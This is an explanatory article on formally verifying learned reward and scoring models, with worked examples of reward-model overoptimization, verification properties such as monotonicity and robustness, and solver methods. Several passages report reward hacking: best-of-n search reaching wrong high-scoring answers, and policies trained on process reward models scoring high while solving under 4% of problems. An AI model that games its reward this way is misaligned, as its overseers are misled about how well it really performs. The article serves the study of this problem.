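# Formal verification of learned reward and scoring models

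## What is a learned scoring model, and what does it mean to prove something about one?

A learned scoring model is a function, fitted to data, that assigns a number to an input such as a board position, a loan application, a robot's next movement, or a paragraph of text. Another process may then use the scores to pick the best option or to train a second system to produce outputs that score well. Formally verifying a scoring model means proving mathematically that its scores satisfy a stated property for every input in a stated set. Researchers can do this for small models whose inputs are a few named quantities, such as speed or income, but they can prove much less about the large models that score text during chatbot training.

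### Three kinds of scorer

A reward model scores outcomes or answers by how good they are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, define the kind that developers use with language models as a function that takes a prompt and a response and produces a score for the quality of the response. Developers often fit it to comparisons. An annotator sees two answers, A and B, and marks the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the marks to the scores:

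P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A roughly three times in four. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a version that divides the gap by a noise level β. With β = 2, the same pair gives 0.62, which suits annotators who often disagree.

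The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a single answer's score means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. A proof that a reward model's score "stays below 5" requires fixing that point first.

A value function estimates the total future reward from a state. If it also takes an action as input, it is usually called Q. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 on reaching its charging station and nothing before that, and its designers multiply the reward by 0.9 for each step of delay after the first. A state from which the robot arrives on its third step then has the value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The reward here is easy to write down, but the value is harder to get because it depends on everything the robot does afterwards, so designers usually train a model to estimate it. A robot with a good Q function can simply take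 the action with the highest Q value in each state.

The remaining kind of score determines a decision directly. A lender's model gives each applicant a number, and the lender approves everyone above a threshold. An image classifier computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest. No second system trains against the score in these cases, although applicants who learn what raises it can look for ways to raise their own.

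### Why good average accuracy is not enough

Accuracy on held-out data, which developers normally use to judge a scorer, is a poor guide once something searches for high scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why with a small example. A generator gives one of three answers to a prompt. The score is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that the third answer has a lot of.

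| Answer | Share of the generator's output | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The scorer gives its highest score to the worst answer, answer 3, even though its scores have a correlation of about 0.88 with true acceptability over the generator's ordinary output. Best-of-n sampling draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Average acceptability is 0.74 with one draw and rises to 0.84 with four. With a hundred draws it falls to 0.47, because answer 3 turns up at least once in 87% of cases and the search keeps it every time. The scorer is the same throughout, but more draws make the search more likely to reach the input where the scorer is wrong.

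Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and optimised answers against the smaller models. The large model's score for those answers (the "gold" score) rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(a − bd), where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the generator's original distribution. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Because the judge was itself a model, the experiment shows a gap between two models, and only by analogy a gap between a model and people.

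Evidence from Aouad and colleagues suggests that more comparisons help, but slowly. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain in true reward grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted that form closely. If this relationship holds, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power.

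Where the errors lie also matters. Under the standard training objective, the optimal policy (the rule by which the system chooses its answers) multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the score and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier for an answer that scores 1.0 is 148 times that for one that scores 0.5. Errors among the highest scores therefore harm training most. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a scorer that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly and misgrades the rest still guides training almost as well as a perfect one at moderate amounts of optimisation. When the errors are at the top instead, quality collapses as optimisation continues. Accuracy averaged over all answers does not measure this difference.

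Experiments broadly support this. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, are a rough guide to policy quality at the low end, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) reports a visual reward model that performed well overall but tended to pass runs in which the robot handled the wrong object. Optimising against that model could raise both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures.

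### Proof, test and statistical guarantee

If the trouble lies in rare inputs that a search will find, we want a statement about all inputs. Formal verification provides one by checking whether a scorer f's output f(x) satisfies a property P for every x in a set of inputs X. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits this question into a condition on the input and a condition that the output must then meet. Together, these two conditions form the specification. A counterexample is a concrete input that meets the input condition but whose output breaks the output condition.

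Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, came upon a clear counterexample by hand. They trained a reward model on images of a grid in which an agent earns 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. On data of the kind it had trained on, the model matched the true reward closely. They then erased the goal from the picture, and the output was close to 1. The model had learned to give 0 if a goal was visible anywhere and 1 if not, which amounts to the same thing as long as there is exactly one goal and the agent hides it by standing on it. One image is enough to refute the specification "no goal in the picture, no reward". No number of ordinary images would have established it. (Policies trained on this faulty reward still did well on the original task, so a false specification does not always mean bad behaviour.)

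A scorer with two inputs between 0 and 1 shows how a proof differs from weaker kinds of evidence:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

This is a very small ReLU network, a neural network whose units output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. Its highest score is 2, at the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The specification "the score never exceeds 1.95" is therefore false, but the only inputs that violate it are in a region at that corner covering 1/1,600 of the square.

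If a tester tries a thousand random inputs, there is about a 54% chance that all of them will pass. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) makes the general point that a test checks a specific input and leaves the rest of the admissible set unchecked. A thousand passes do give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of random inputs break the rule. That conclusion is true here, but it is of little use against a search for high scores, which heads straight for the corner where the rule fails.

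Statistical guarantees need no access to the inside of the model and work for models of any size, but they depend on an assumption about where the inputs come from. Conformal prediction, for example, uses errors on a held-out calibration set to bound the error rate on new cases. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that this bound holds only if the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, which means roughly that mixing up their order would make no statistical difference. Training against a scorer breaks this condition because it deliberately changes which outputs appear. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) address this case in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They aim to keep the probability that a newly chosen policy exceeds a risk limit below a set level δ, even though each policy shapes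 the data for the next, but they achieve this only asymptotically, in the limit of many rounds.

A paper on scoring models can use the term "formal verification" without proving anything about the scorer's output on each input. *VeriBound* (2026), for example, gives bounds for process reward models (scorers that grade the separate steps of an argument) "trained with formal verification tools". These are statistical bounds on how well the scorer generalises to new data.

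A verifier is a program that attempts a proof. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. The two-input network shows how a useful verifier can be sound but incomplete. The specification "the score never exceeds 2.5" is true of this network. A quick method bounds each unit separately, finds at most 2 for one and at most 1 for the other, and adds them to get 3. Because 3 is above 2.5, the method returns "unknown". Its bound is too high because one unit peaks at x₂ = 0 and the other at x₂ = 1, so no input maximizes both.

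Closing such gaps takes computation. The general problem is NP-hard, so the running time of every known algorithm can grow extremely fast with the size of the network, and according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), leading verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. They do not willingly give up soundness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring rules of the field's annual competition, which reflect the same priority. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide its counterexample, and the organisers run that input through the network.

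Even a sound proof is about the network as a mathematical object, whereas the computer running it rounds its calculations. In single-precision arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1, and changing the order of operations can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to build networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the computation, and which misled every verifier they tested. Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident, but ordinary rounding can make a property fail if it holds only by a very small margin.

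In reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards", "verifiable" means that a program can check each answer, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names the absence of reward model error as the key advantage of the method, because there is no learned scorer. The check may still be too weak, as when incorrect code passes poor tests. The program verifies one answer at a time, whereas formal verification of a scoring model proves something about the scorer over a whole set of inputs. This becomes relevant where no program can do the marking, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the typical case of judging whether a response is helpful.

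### Two routes to a provable scorer

A verifier can sometimes prove properties of a small trained scorer without modifying it. Otherwise, the designer has to make the scorer easier to verify.

One route is distillation, which trains a simpler model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the larger one, the teacher. The student might be a decision tree with a few dozen branches, which a solver can go through exhaustively. The student's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the teacher's.

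A proof about the student does not by itself prove anything about the teacher. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, point out that a simple model fitted to a reward function will usually not be equivalent to it, and Michaud and colleagues preferred to examine reward functions directly because the original may contain failures that the simplified version does not capture. High fidelity is not enough, because designers normally measure it on samples, which may omit the inputs that matter. A bound that holds on every input in the set would be enough. If the two models differ by at most 0.1 on all of those inputs, and the student never exceeds 2.5, then the teacher never exceeds 2.6. But proving that bound requires verifying a statement about the teacher, which distillation was meant to avoid. In practice, the proof is worth having when the student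 replaces the teacher in the deployed system, which means accepting whatever performance the student loses.

The other route is to train the scorer under constraints, so that the proof applies directly to the model in use. Some designs guarantee the property for any setting of the parameters. Others add a penalty for the worst violation that a verifier cannot rule out. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tried such a penalty on networks that predict settings for electricity grids and found much smaller certified worst-case violations than in networks trained without it. These networks are not scorers, but the method carries over. Because the penalty reduces violations without necessarily eliminating them, a verifier is still needed after training to establish what the finished network guarantees. The designer must also choose the property before training, whereas a simple enough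 student lets her check properties that someone thinks of later.

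## Which properties of a score can be written down and proved?

A designer who wants a proof has to choose a property that a formula can express. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with

s(i, d, a) = 40 + 0.6i − 0.3d + 0.5·max(0, d − i − 20) − 0.5·max(0, 30 − a)

where i is yearly income and d is debt, both in thousands of dollars, and a is age in years. Incomes run from 0 to 100, debts from 0 to 50 and ages from 20 to 70, and these ranges make up the input set X. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. Income raises the score, debt usually lowers it, and applicants under 30 lose up to five points. The middle term is a mistake of the kind that training can leave behind where data are thin. Once an applicant's debt exceeds her income by more than 20, further debt earns her points.

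Below, x and x′ are two applicants, and dist(x, x′) is the largest difference between them on any one input, counting a thousand dollars or a year as one unit.

### Properties of one input at a time

An output bound requires L ≤ s(x) ≤ U for every x in X. The tightest bounds here are L = 29 and U = 100. A bound rules out arbitrarily large or small scores, but it doesn't determine who gets the high ones. The inputs with the lowest and highest scores can still reveal a fault. The lowest score, 29, goes to a 20-year-old with no income and a debt of 20, while the same person with a debt of 50 scores 35 but should do worse.

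An ordering property compares two options for the same applicant. Suppose the lender scores a larger loan with t(i, d, a) = 20 + 0.9i − 0.6d and wants the smaller loan to score higher for people on modest incomes. The formula s(x) > t(x) for every x in X with i ≤ 40 is true, with a gap of at least 3 points. If the lender extends the region to i ≤ 60, the formula becomes false, because a 20-year-old with an income of 60 and no debt scores 71 for the small loan and 74 for the large one. For a value function, an ordering property could be Q(x, brake) > Q(x, accelerate) for every state x with an obstacle close ahead. If it holds, a system that picks the highest-scoring action will never accelerate in those states, though it might not brake, because a third action could outscore both. The proof does not apply outside the stated region.

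Agreement with a reference function g requires |s(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X. Let g be the lender's old scorecard, 40 + 0.6i − 0.3d. The smallest ε that works is 15, the largest gap between the two scores, which occurs at an income of 0, a debt of 50 and any age from 30 up. If all inputs in X are equally likely, the average gap is under one point, so the two scorers would look almost interchangeable in a check on random samples. With a small ε, agreement is the strongest property here because it fixes the score everywhere to within ε of g, but this also means that any large errors in g carry over to s.

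These three properties are global because they cover the whole input set or a large named region of it, while robustness around one input is local. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a classifier ε-robust at an input if every input within distance ε of it receives the same class. Suppose an applicant x₀ has an income of 50, a debt of 20 and an age of 40, and scores 64. The property "everyone within 4 units of x₀ also gets approval" is written s(x) ≥ 60 whenever dist(x, x₀) ≤ 4. It is true because the worst case, an income of 46 and a debt of 24, scores 60.4. It fails at a distance of 5, where an income of 45 and a debt of 25 score 59.5.

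Such a proof covers one applicant and others whose data are close to hers. Developers often attempt the proof for every input in a test set and report the percentage for which it succeeds. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) point out that this percentage is informative only if future inputs resemble the test set. Several of the definitions below come from their study of spam and malware detection, *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*.

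### Properties that compare two inputs

When robustness is defined around a fixed input x₀, one evaluation of the scorer is enough to tell whether another input is a counterexample. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain that when the reference point can be any input, a counterexample has to be a pair of inputs. Such properties are called hyperproperties.

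Monotonicity in income is one property that can be written down and proved. For all x and x′ in X, if x′ has at least as much income as x and the same debt and age, then s(x) ≤ s(x′). This is true of the loan scorer, where an extra thousand dollars of income always adds at least 0.1 to the score. The corresponding property for debt, that more debt never raises the score, is false. At an income of 10 and an age of 40, a debt of 30 gives a score of 37 and a debt of 50 gives 41. The formula has to hold the other inputs equal, because otherwise the property would require that a higher earner never score lower, however much more she owed.

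Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that regulators impose monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing. Experts can also choose it in advance, based on their knowledge of a subject. In *Interpretable Set Functions*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) built a model that predicts a product's sales from its customer reviews, in which raising a review's star rating can never lower the prediction. Monotonicity constrains the direction of an effect but not its size, so an extra star could raise predicted sales by one or by a thousand.

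Stability limits how much the score can change when one input changes. For an input j and a constant c, it requires |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ c whenever x and x′ differ only in j, by any amount. The smallest constants for the loan scorer are 5 for age, 15 for debt and 60 for income. An applicant who lies only about her debt can therefore gain at most 15 points. Chen and colleagues use the property for inputs that an attacker can change easily. The bound for a single input does not limit what an applicant can gain by changing several inputs together.

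Independence from an input is stability with c = 0. The loan scorer is not independent of age. An applicant with an income of 40 and no debt scores 59 at age 20 and 64 at age 30, so the lender turns down the younger applicant. Wurm argues that exact independence is the wrong specification for a trained model, because a network will fail it, usually by a margin too small to matter, if the irrelevant input correlates with anything in the training data. Stability with a small c is a more practical requirement.

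A single counterexample also doesn't show how common the problem is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) therefore count the regions of the input space in which changing a protected attribute such as age can move the score by more than a set margin. A designer can trivially satisfy independence by withholding the attribute from the model, but Boetius and Leue warn that this is not enough for fairness in practice. For instance, a model given years of employment would still pick up much of the effect of age.

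A Lipschitz bound limits how much the score can change, in proportion to how far all the inputs move together: |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ K·dist(x, x′). The smallest such K, the Lipschitz constant, is 1.4 for the loan scorer. Moving each input by one unit can change the score by 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4 where the mistaken term is zero and the applicant is under 30. The constant depends on the inputs' units, so Chen and colleagues divide each input's change by its standard deviation before measuring distance.

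Decision trees cannot meet a Lipschitz bound unless they are constant. Suppose a tree adds 5 points at an income of 50. Two applicants with incomes of 49.999 and 50.001 differ by 0.002 in income and 5 points in score, a ratio of 2,500, and a closer pair on either side of 50 gives a higher ratio. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give these jumps as the reason tree ensembles (sums of many trees) are not globally robust. The tree in this example is still monotone in income. Chen and colleagues offer a version of the bound that trees can satisfy. It fixes ε in advance and requires only that the scores of applicants within ε of each other differ by at most c·ε points, which permits small jumps.

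Local robustness is too strict a requirement when applied to every input. If a lender requires any two applicants within ε of each other to receive the same decision, only a scorer that approves everyone or no one passes, because a chain of small steps connects every applicant to every other. Fukuda and colleagues instead require the outputs for any two inputs within ε to differ by at most δ. The loan scorer satisfies this with ε = 4 and δ = 5.6. Another solution is to exempt applicants near the threshold, as Chen and colleagues do with a "high confidence" property. For example, because the loan scorer's stability constant is 5, anyone who scores at least 65 stays approved whatever her age.

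The global bound covers everyone but can be too coarse for a particular case. For x₀, who scores 64, it guarantees only 64 − 5.6 = 58.4 within 4 units, which is not enough for approval. The local proof succeeded because age has no effect on anyone over 30. Any of the two-input properties becomes a local, one-input property if the designer fixes x to a known applicant, because s(x) is then just a number. Monotonicity in income at x₀, for example, becomes the requirement that nobody with the same debt and age and a higher income scores below 64. (Lyapunov and barrier conditions, which control engineers use, also compare two inputs, in their case a state and the state that follows it.)

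### What a second input costs the solver

A solver works on a formula with variables for the network's inputs and the value of each unit. Wurm shows that the size of this formula grows in proportion to the size of the network. For a property that compares two inputs, the formula must contain two copies of the network, with constraints that relate their inputs and a condition that compares their outputs. *CertiFair* (2022), a method for proving fairness properties, calls the result a product network. Boetius and Leue add a small network that generates the pair of inputs and another that checks the pair of outputs. A verifier made for one-input properties can then handle the whole construction, as long as it accepts networks of any architecture.

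A second copy of the network doubles the size of the formula, but the solver's work can grow much faster. Each ReLU unit is either active or at zero, and in the worst case a solver must consider every combination. The loan scorer has two units that can switch, so a one-input property involves at most 4 cases. Two copies have four such units and at most 16 cases. For a network with 50 units, the count goes from about 10¹⁵ to about 10³⁰. Real solvers avoid most of these cases, and sometimes a unit must take the same value in both copies, which reduces the count. For monotonicity in income, both applicants have the same age, so the age unit takes the same value in both copies and at most 8 cases remain.

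Verifying a property that compares two inputs falls in the same complexity class as verifying a property of one input. Wurm finds that verifying output bounds, monotonicity, independence and exact agreement between two networks is co-NP-complete in each case for ReLU networks. Co-NP-complete problems are hard, but a counterexample is quick to check once found.

Analyzing the copies separately also loses information. If a verifier establishes only that each copy of the loan scorer outputs something between 29 and 100, it must allow for a difference of 71 points, even between applicants one unit apart, whose scores actually differ by at most 1.4. The methods that Fukuda and colleagues describe therefore also track the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other copy through the network.

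### Proved properties and a wrong ranking

A scorer that gives every applicant 50 points passes nearly all of these tests. It is bounded, monotone in income and debt, independent of age, and robust around every input, with a Lipschitz constant of 0. But it is useless because it doesn't distinguish between applicants. A designer can exclude it by requiring, for example, that an extra $10,000 of income raise the score by at least one point.

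That does not solve the problem. Consider

h(i, d, a) = 40 + 0.1i − 0.6d

This scorer's output stays between 10 and 50, improves with income and worsens with debt. The scorer ignores age and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.7. It does better than s on monotonicity, independence and smoothness. Suppose two applicants are both 40, and past records show a 3% default rate for people like the first and 12% for people like the second.

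| Applicant | Income | Debt | Default rate | s | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 3% | 85 | 31 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 12% | 49 | 36 |

The flawed scorer s correctly ranks A first, while h ranks B first. Applicant A has more income but also more debt, and monotonicity does not determine how much extra income makes up for a given amount of extra debt. It determines the order of two applicants only when one is at least as good as the other on every input. If inputs vary independently, this is true of half of all random pairs with two inputs, and one pair in 512 with ten.

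Language-model scorers show a similar pattern in tests on samples. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a mathematics solution or changing its length moved the scores of two process reward models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, as one would want. But when the researchers paired solutions with unrelated questions, the scores from one of the two models mostly stayed high. Language models that they trained against process reward models reached scores above 0.9 while solving under 4% of the problems.

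A sensible scorer can also violate a property that sounds reasonable, so a failed proof may mean that the specification is wrong. Chandra and colleagues searched near 2,200 test inputs for robustness violations in a published tree classifier and found 258. In 35 of these, nearby training examples had different labels, so a change of class was expected. In 137, the nearby examples all had the same label, which suggests a fault in the model. The other 86 had too little nearby data to tell.

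### Why "the score matches what people want" is missing

To state formally that a score matches what people want, we would need a reference function g, where g(x) is how much people want x. Nobody has such a g. A developer who could write it down would use it as the score instead of training a model.

One substitute for a written specification is a record of human judgements. The developer can require r(A) > r(B) for each pair in which an annotator preferred A, but this tests only the recorded pairs. Another substitute is a second trained model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using "specification networks" where nobody can write a specification by hand, and suggests that regulators might supply them. A proof then shows only that two learned functions agree. If annotators favoured long answers and both models learned the same bias, the proof would succeed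 without revealing it.

*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a research review, treats a complete specification of a learned model as out of reach and recommends partial ones, which state conditions that any correct model must meet. For a lender, monotonicity in debt is one such condition. Failing it shows that s is wrong somewhere, but h meets it and is also wrong. More conditions exclude more bad scorers, but they cannot show that the remaining ones rank outcomes as people would.

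### Where proofs are cheap

How hard a property is to prove depends as much on the type of model as on the property. Wurm notes that for a linear model, the standard questions reduce to linear programs, which computers solve quickly. For a single decision tree, a program can check each leaf (the end of a branch), or each pair of leaves when the property compares two inputs. Tree ensembles are harder to check because the leaves of different trees combine in very many ways, and Naik and colleagues report that finding a pair of inputs that violates independence is NP-hard for ensembles. Other models guarantee a property through their structure. The lattice models of Cotter and colleagues combine inputs through interpolated look-up tables, and making every layer monotone makes the whole model monotone.

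In the table, each formula must hold for every x, or every pair x and x′, in X.

| Property | Formula | What it excludes | Cheap to prove on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | L ≤ s(x) ≤ U | Scores outside a fixed range | Linear models, single trees, networks that clip their output |
| Ordering | s(x) > t(x) if x is in region R | Preferring the second option to the first in R | Linear models, single trees |
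| Agreement with g | −ε ≤ s(x) − g(x) ≤ ε | Departures from g of more than ε | Two linear models, two small trees |
| Robustness around x₀ | s(x) ≥ 60 if dist(x, x₀) ≤ ε | A refusal close to an approved applicant x₀ | Linear models, single trees, small ReLU networks when ε is small |
| Monotonicity in j | s(x) ≤ s(x′) if x′ is at least as high in j and otherwise equal | Losing points by raising j | Linear models, single trees, lattice models with monotone layers |
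| Stability in j | s(x) − s(x′) ≤ c if x and x′ differ only in j | Changes of more than c through j alone | Linear models, single trees, models that add one separate term per input |
| Independence from j | s(x) = s(x′) if x and x′ differ only in j | Any direct effect of j | Models that do not receive j, linear models, single trees |
| Lipschitz bound | s(x) − s(x′) ≤ K·dist(x, x′) | Jumps and steep slopes | Linear models; ReLU networks if a loose K, computed from the weights, is enough |

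## How does a solver prove a property of a neural scorer?

A solver proves a property by showing that no counterexample to it can exist. A scorer with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units is enough to show how:

s(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU(z) is the larger of zero and z, so at least one of the two units always outputs zero, and s is the distance between the two inputs. This means s never exceeds 1 and never exceeds x₁ + x₂. A solver works only from the network's weights, and some methods prove the first bound but not the second. Below, z stands for x₁ − x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1.

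### Bounds from intervals and from lines

Interval arithmetic, the method that requires the least computation, passes a range through the network one operation at a time and so bounds each unit separately. Since z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This upper bound is too loose to prove s ≤ 1 because the method does not account for both units depending on the same z.

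Linear bound propagation keeps track of that dependence by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Using this line for both units gives

s ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The z terms cancel, and this proves s ≤ 1.

In general, if a unit's input ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works as a lower line. In a deeper network, the solver starts at the output and replaces units with lines, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound on the score, it uses the upper line where a unit's weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues,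 2025) uses this kind of bound, with one linear function of the inputs below the network and another above it. The solver can easily maximize a linear function over a box by setting each input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the choice of α. Suppose the solver has to show that s is never negative. With α = 1 for ReLU(z) and α = 0 for ReLU(−z), the lower bound on s is z, which can be as low as −1. With the same α for both units, the lower bound is 0, which proves the property. Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, adjusts these slopes step by step to make the final bound as tight as it can.

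The same approach can bound a scorer's slope, which helps prove monotonicity. If the slope with respect to income is never negative, extra income never lowers the score. Vertovec and colleagues derived slope bounds for barrier functions, which control engineers use to show that a system stays in a safe region. A network's slope is a product of one term per layer, and a product of two unknowns is not linear, so they bound it with the McCormick relaxation, an inequality from the 1970s. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀. The right-hand side is linear in a and b because a₀ and b₀ are known numbers.

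### Splitting into cases

The solver cannot prove s ≤ x₁ + x₂ from these lines, because they give only s ≤ 1. Its upper bound on s − x₁ − x₂ is therefore 1 − x₁ − x₂, which is 1 at the origin, where the true value is 0. Different lines would not help, because no straight line above ReLU(z) on this range is lower than (z + 1)/2.

The solver can split the problem on the sign of z instead. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then s = x₁ − x₂, so s − x₁ − x₂ = −2x₂, which is never positive. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the same calculation gives −2x₁. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

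This method is called branch and bound. The solver computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, drops the parts it can now prove, and continues with the rest. In each case, it needs to apply the split condition throughout the network. If it fixes the first unit as active but still lets the second unit's input range from −1 to 1, the bound on s − x₁ − x₂ is 0.5 instead of 0, and the solver has to split again. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique for including the split conditions in the bound calculation.

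A solver can also split the input set. If it divides the square into quarters, even interval arithmetic proves s ≤ 1. In the two quarters on the diagonal, each unit is at most 0.5. In the other two, one unit is always zero and the other is at most 1. Vertovec and colleagues subdivide the input region where the bounds are too loose and process many pieces in parallel.

But input splitting never proves s ≤ x₁ + x₂ exactly. After the first quartering, linear bounds prove the property in three of the smaller squares and leave a gap of 0.5 in the one at the origin. Each further quartering there halves the gap, but it never reaches zero because s equals x₁ + x₂ at the origin, which leaves no margin. After seven rounds the solver has proved s ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 0.01, which would be good enough for most purposes.

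A solver that searched only for proofs would run needlessly on false properties. Monotonicity in x₁, for example, can be refuted with two evaluations of the scorer, since moving from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) raises x₁ but lowers s from 1 to 0.5. Many tools therefore search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. A common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves an input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation and returns it to the permitted set if it leaves. In this example, almost any starting point with x₁ < x₂ works, because raising x₁ slightly from there always lowers the score.

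### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Satisfiability solvers test a property by searching for a counterexample. For s ≤ x₁ + x₂, let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the two units. The solver searches for values with y₁ + y₂ > x₁ + x₂. Reluplex, an algorithm that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, to handle ReLU units. It was first used on aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

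At the start, Reluplex allows a unit's output not to match its input. The values x₁ = x₂ = 0, y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 satisfy all the linear constraints, but y₁ is wrong, because a unit with input 0 should output 0. The algorithm corrects y₁ to 0. That breaks the inequality, so a simplex step raises y₂, and now y₂ is wrong. Reluplex splits on a unit only when repairs to it keep failing, because many units in a typical network never need splitting. Here, the split gives two cases. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the inequality becomes −2x₂ > 0, which is impossible, and the other case fails in the same way. No counterexample exists, so the property holds.

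Later solvers also use failed cases to rule out others. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from general-purpose logic solvers. When a combination of unit states is impossible, the solver records the reason as a rule and skips every other combination that breaks it. In the worked example, the rule is that the two units can never both be positive. In a large network, one such rule about two units removes a quarter of all the combinations.

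Mixed-integer programming encodes the same problem for a general optimiser such as Gurobi. Each unit gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints on its output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ δ, y ≤ z + 1 − δ

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. The optimiser maximises s − x₁ − x₂ and returns 0, which proves the property. It first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2y ≤ z + 1, the same upper line that linear bound propagation uses. The optimiser closes the remaining gap by treating δ = 0 and δ = 1 as separate cases.

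The number 1 in those constraints comes from the range of z. If the only known range for z were −10 to 10, the initial line would be much higher and the search longer. For this reason, α,β-CROWN computes tight ranges by bound propagation before it calls the optimiser, which it uses only for smaller networks. According to Vertovec and colleagues, barrier-function verifiers based on satisfiability solvers or mixed-integer programming scale poorly as the network grows.

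The table compares the methods. "Complete" here refers to ReLU networks and exact arithmetic.

| Method | Proves s ≤ 1 | Proves s ≤ x₁ + x₂ | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | No, its bound is 2 | No | No |
| Linear bound propagation | Yes | No, it leaves a gap of 1 | No |
| Branch and bound on inputs | Yes | No, the gap shrinks but stays | Only if the property holds with some margin or fails |
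| Branch and bound on units | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it solves each fully split case exactly |
| Reluplex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes | Yes | Yes |

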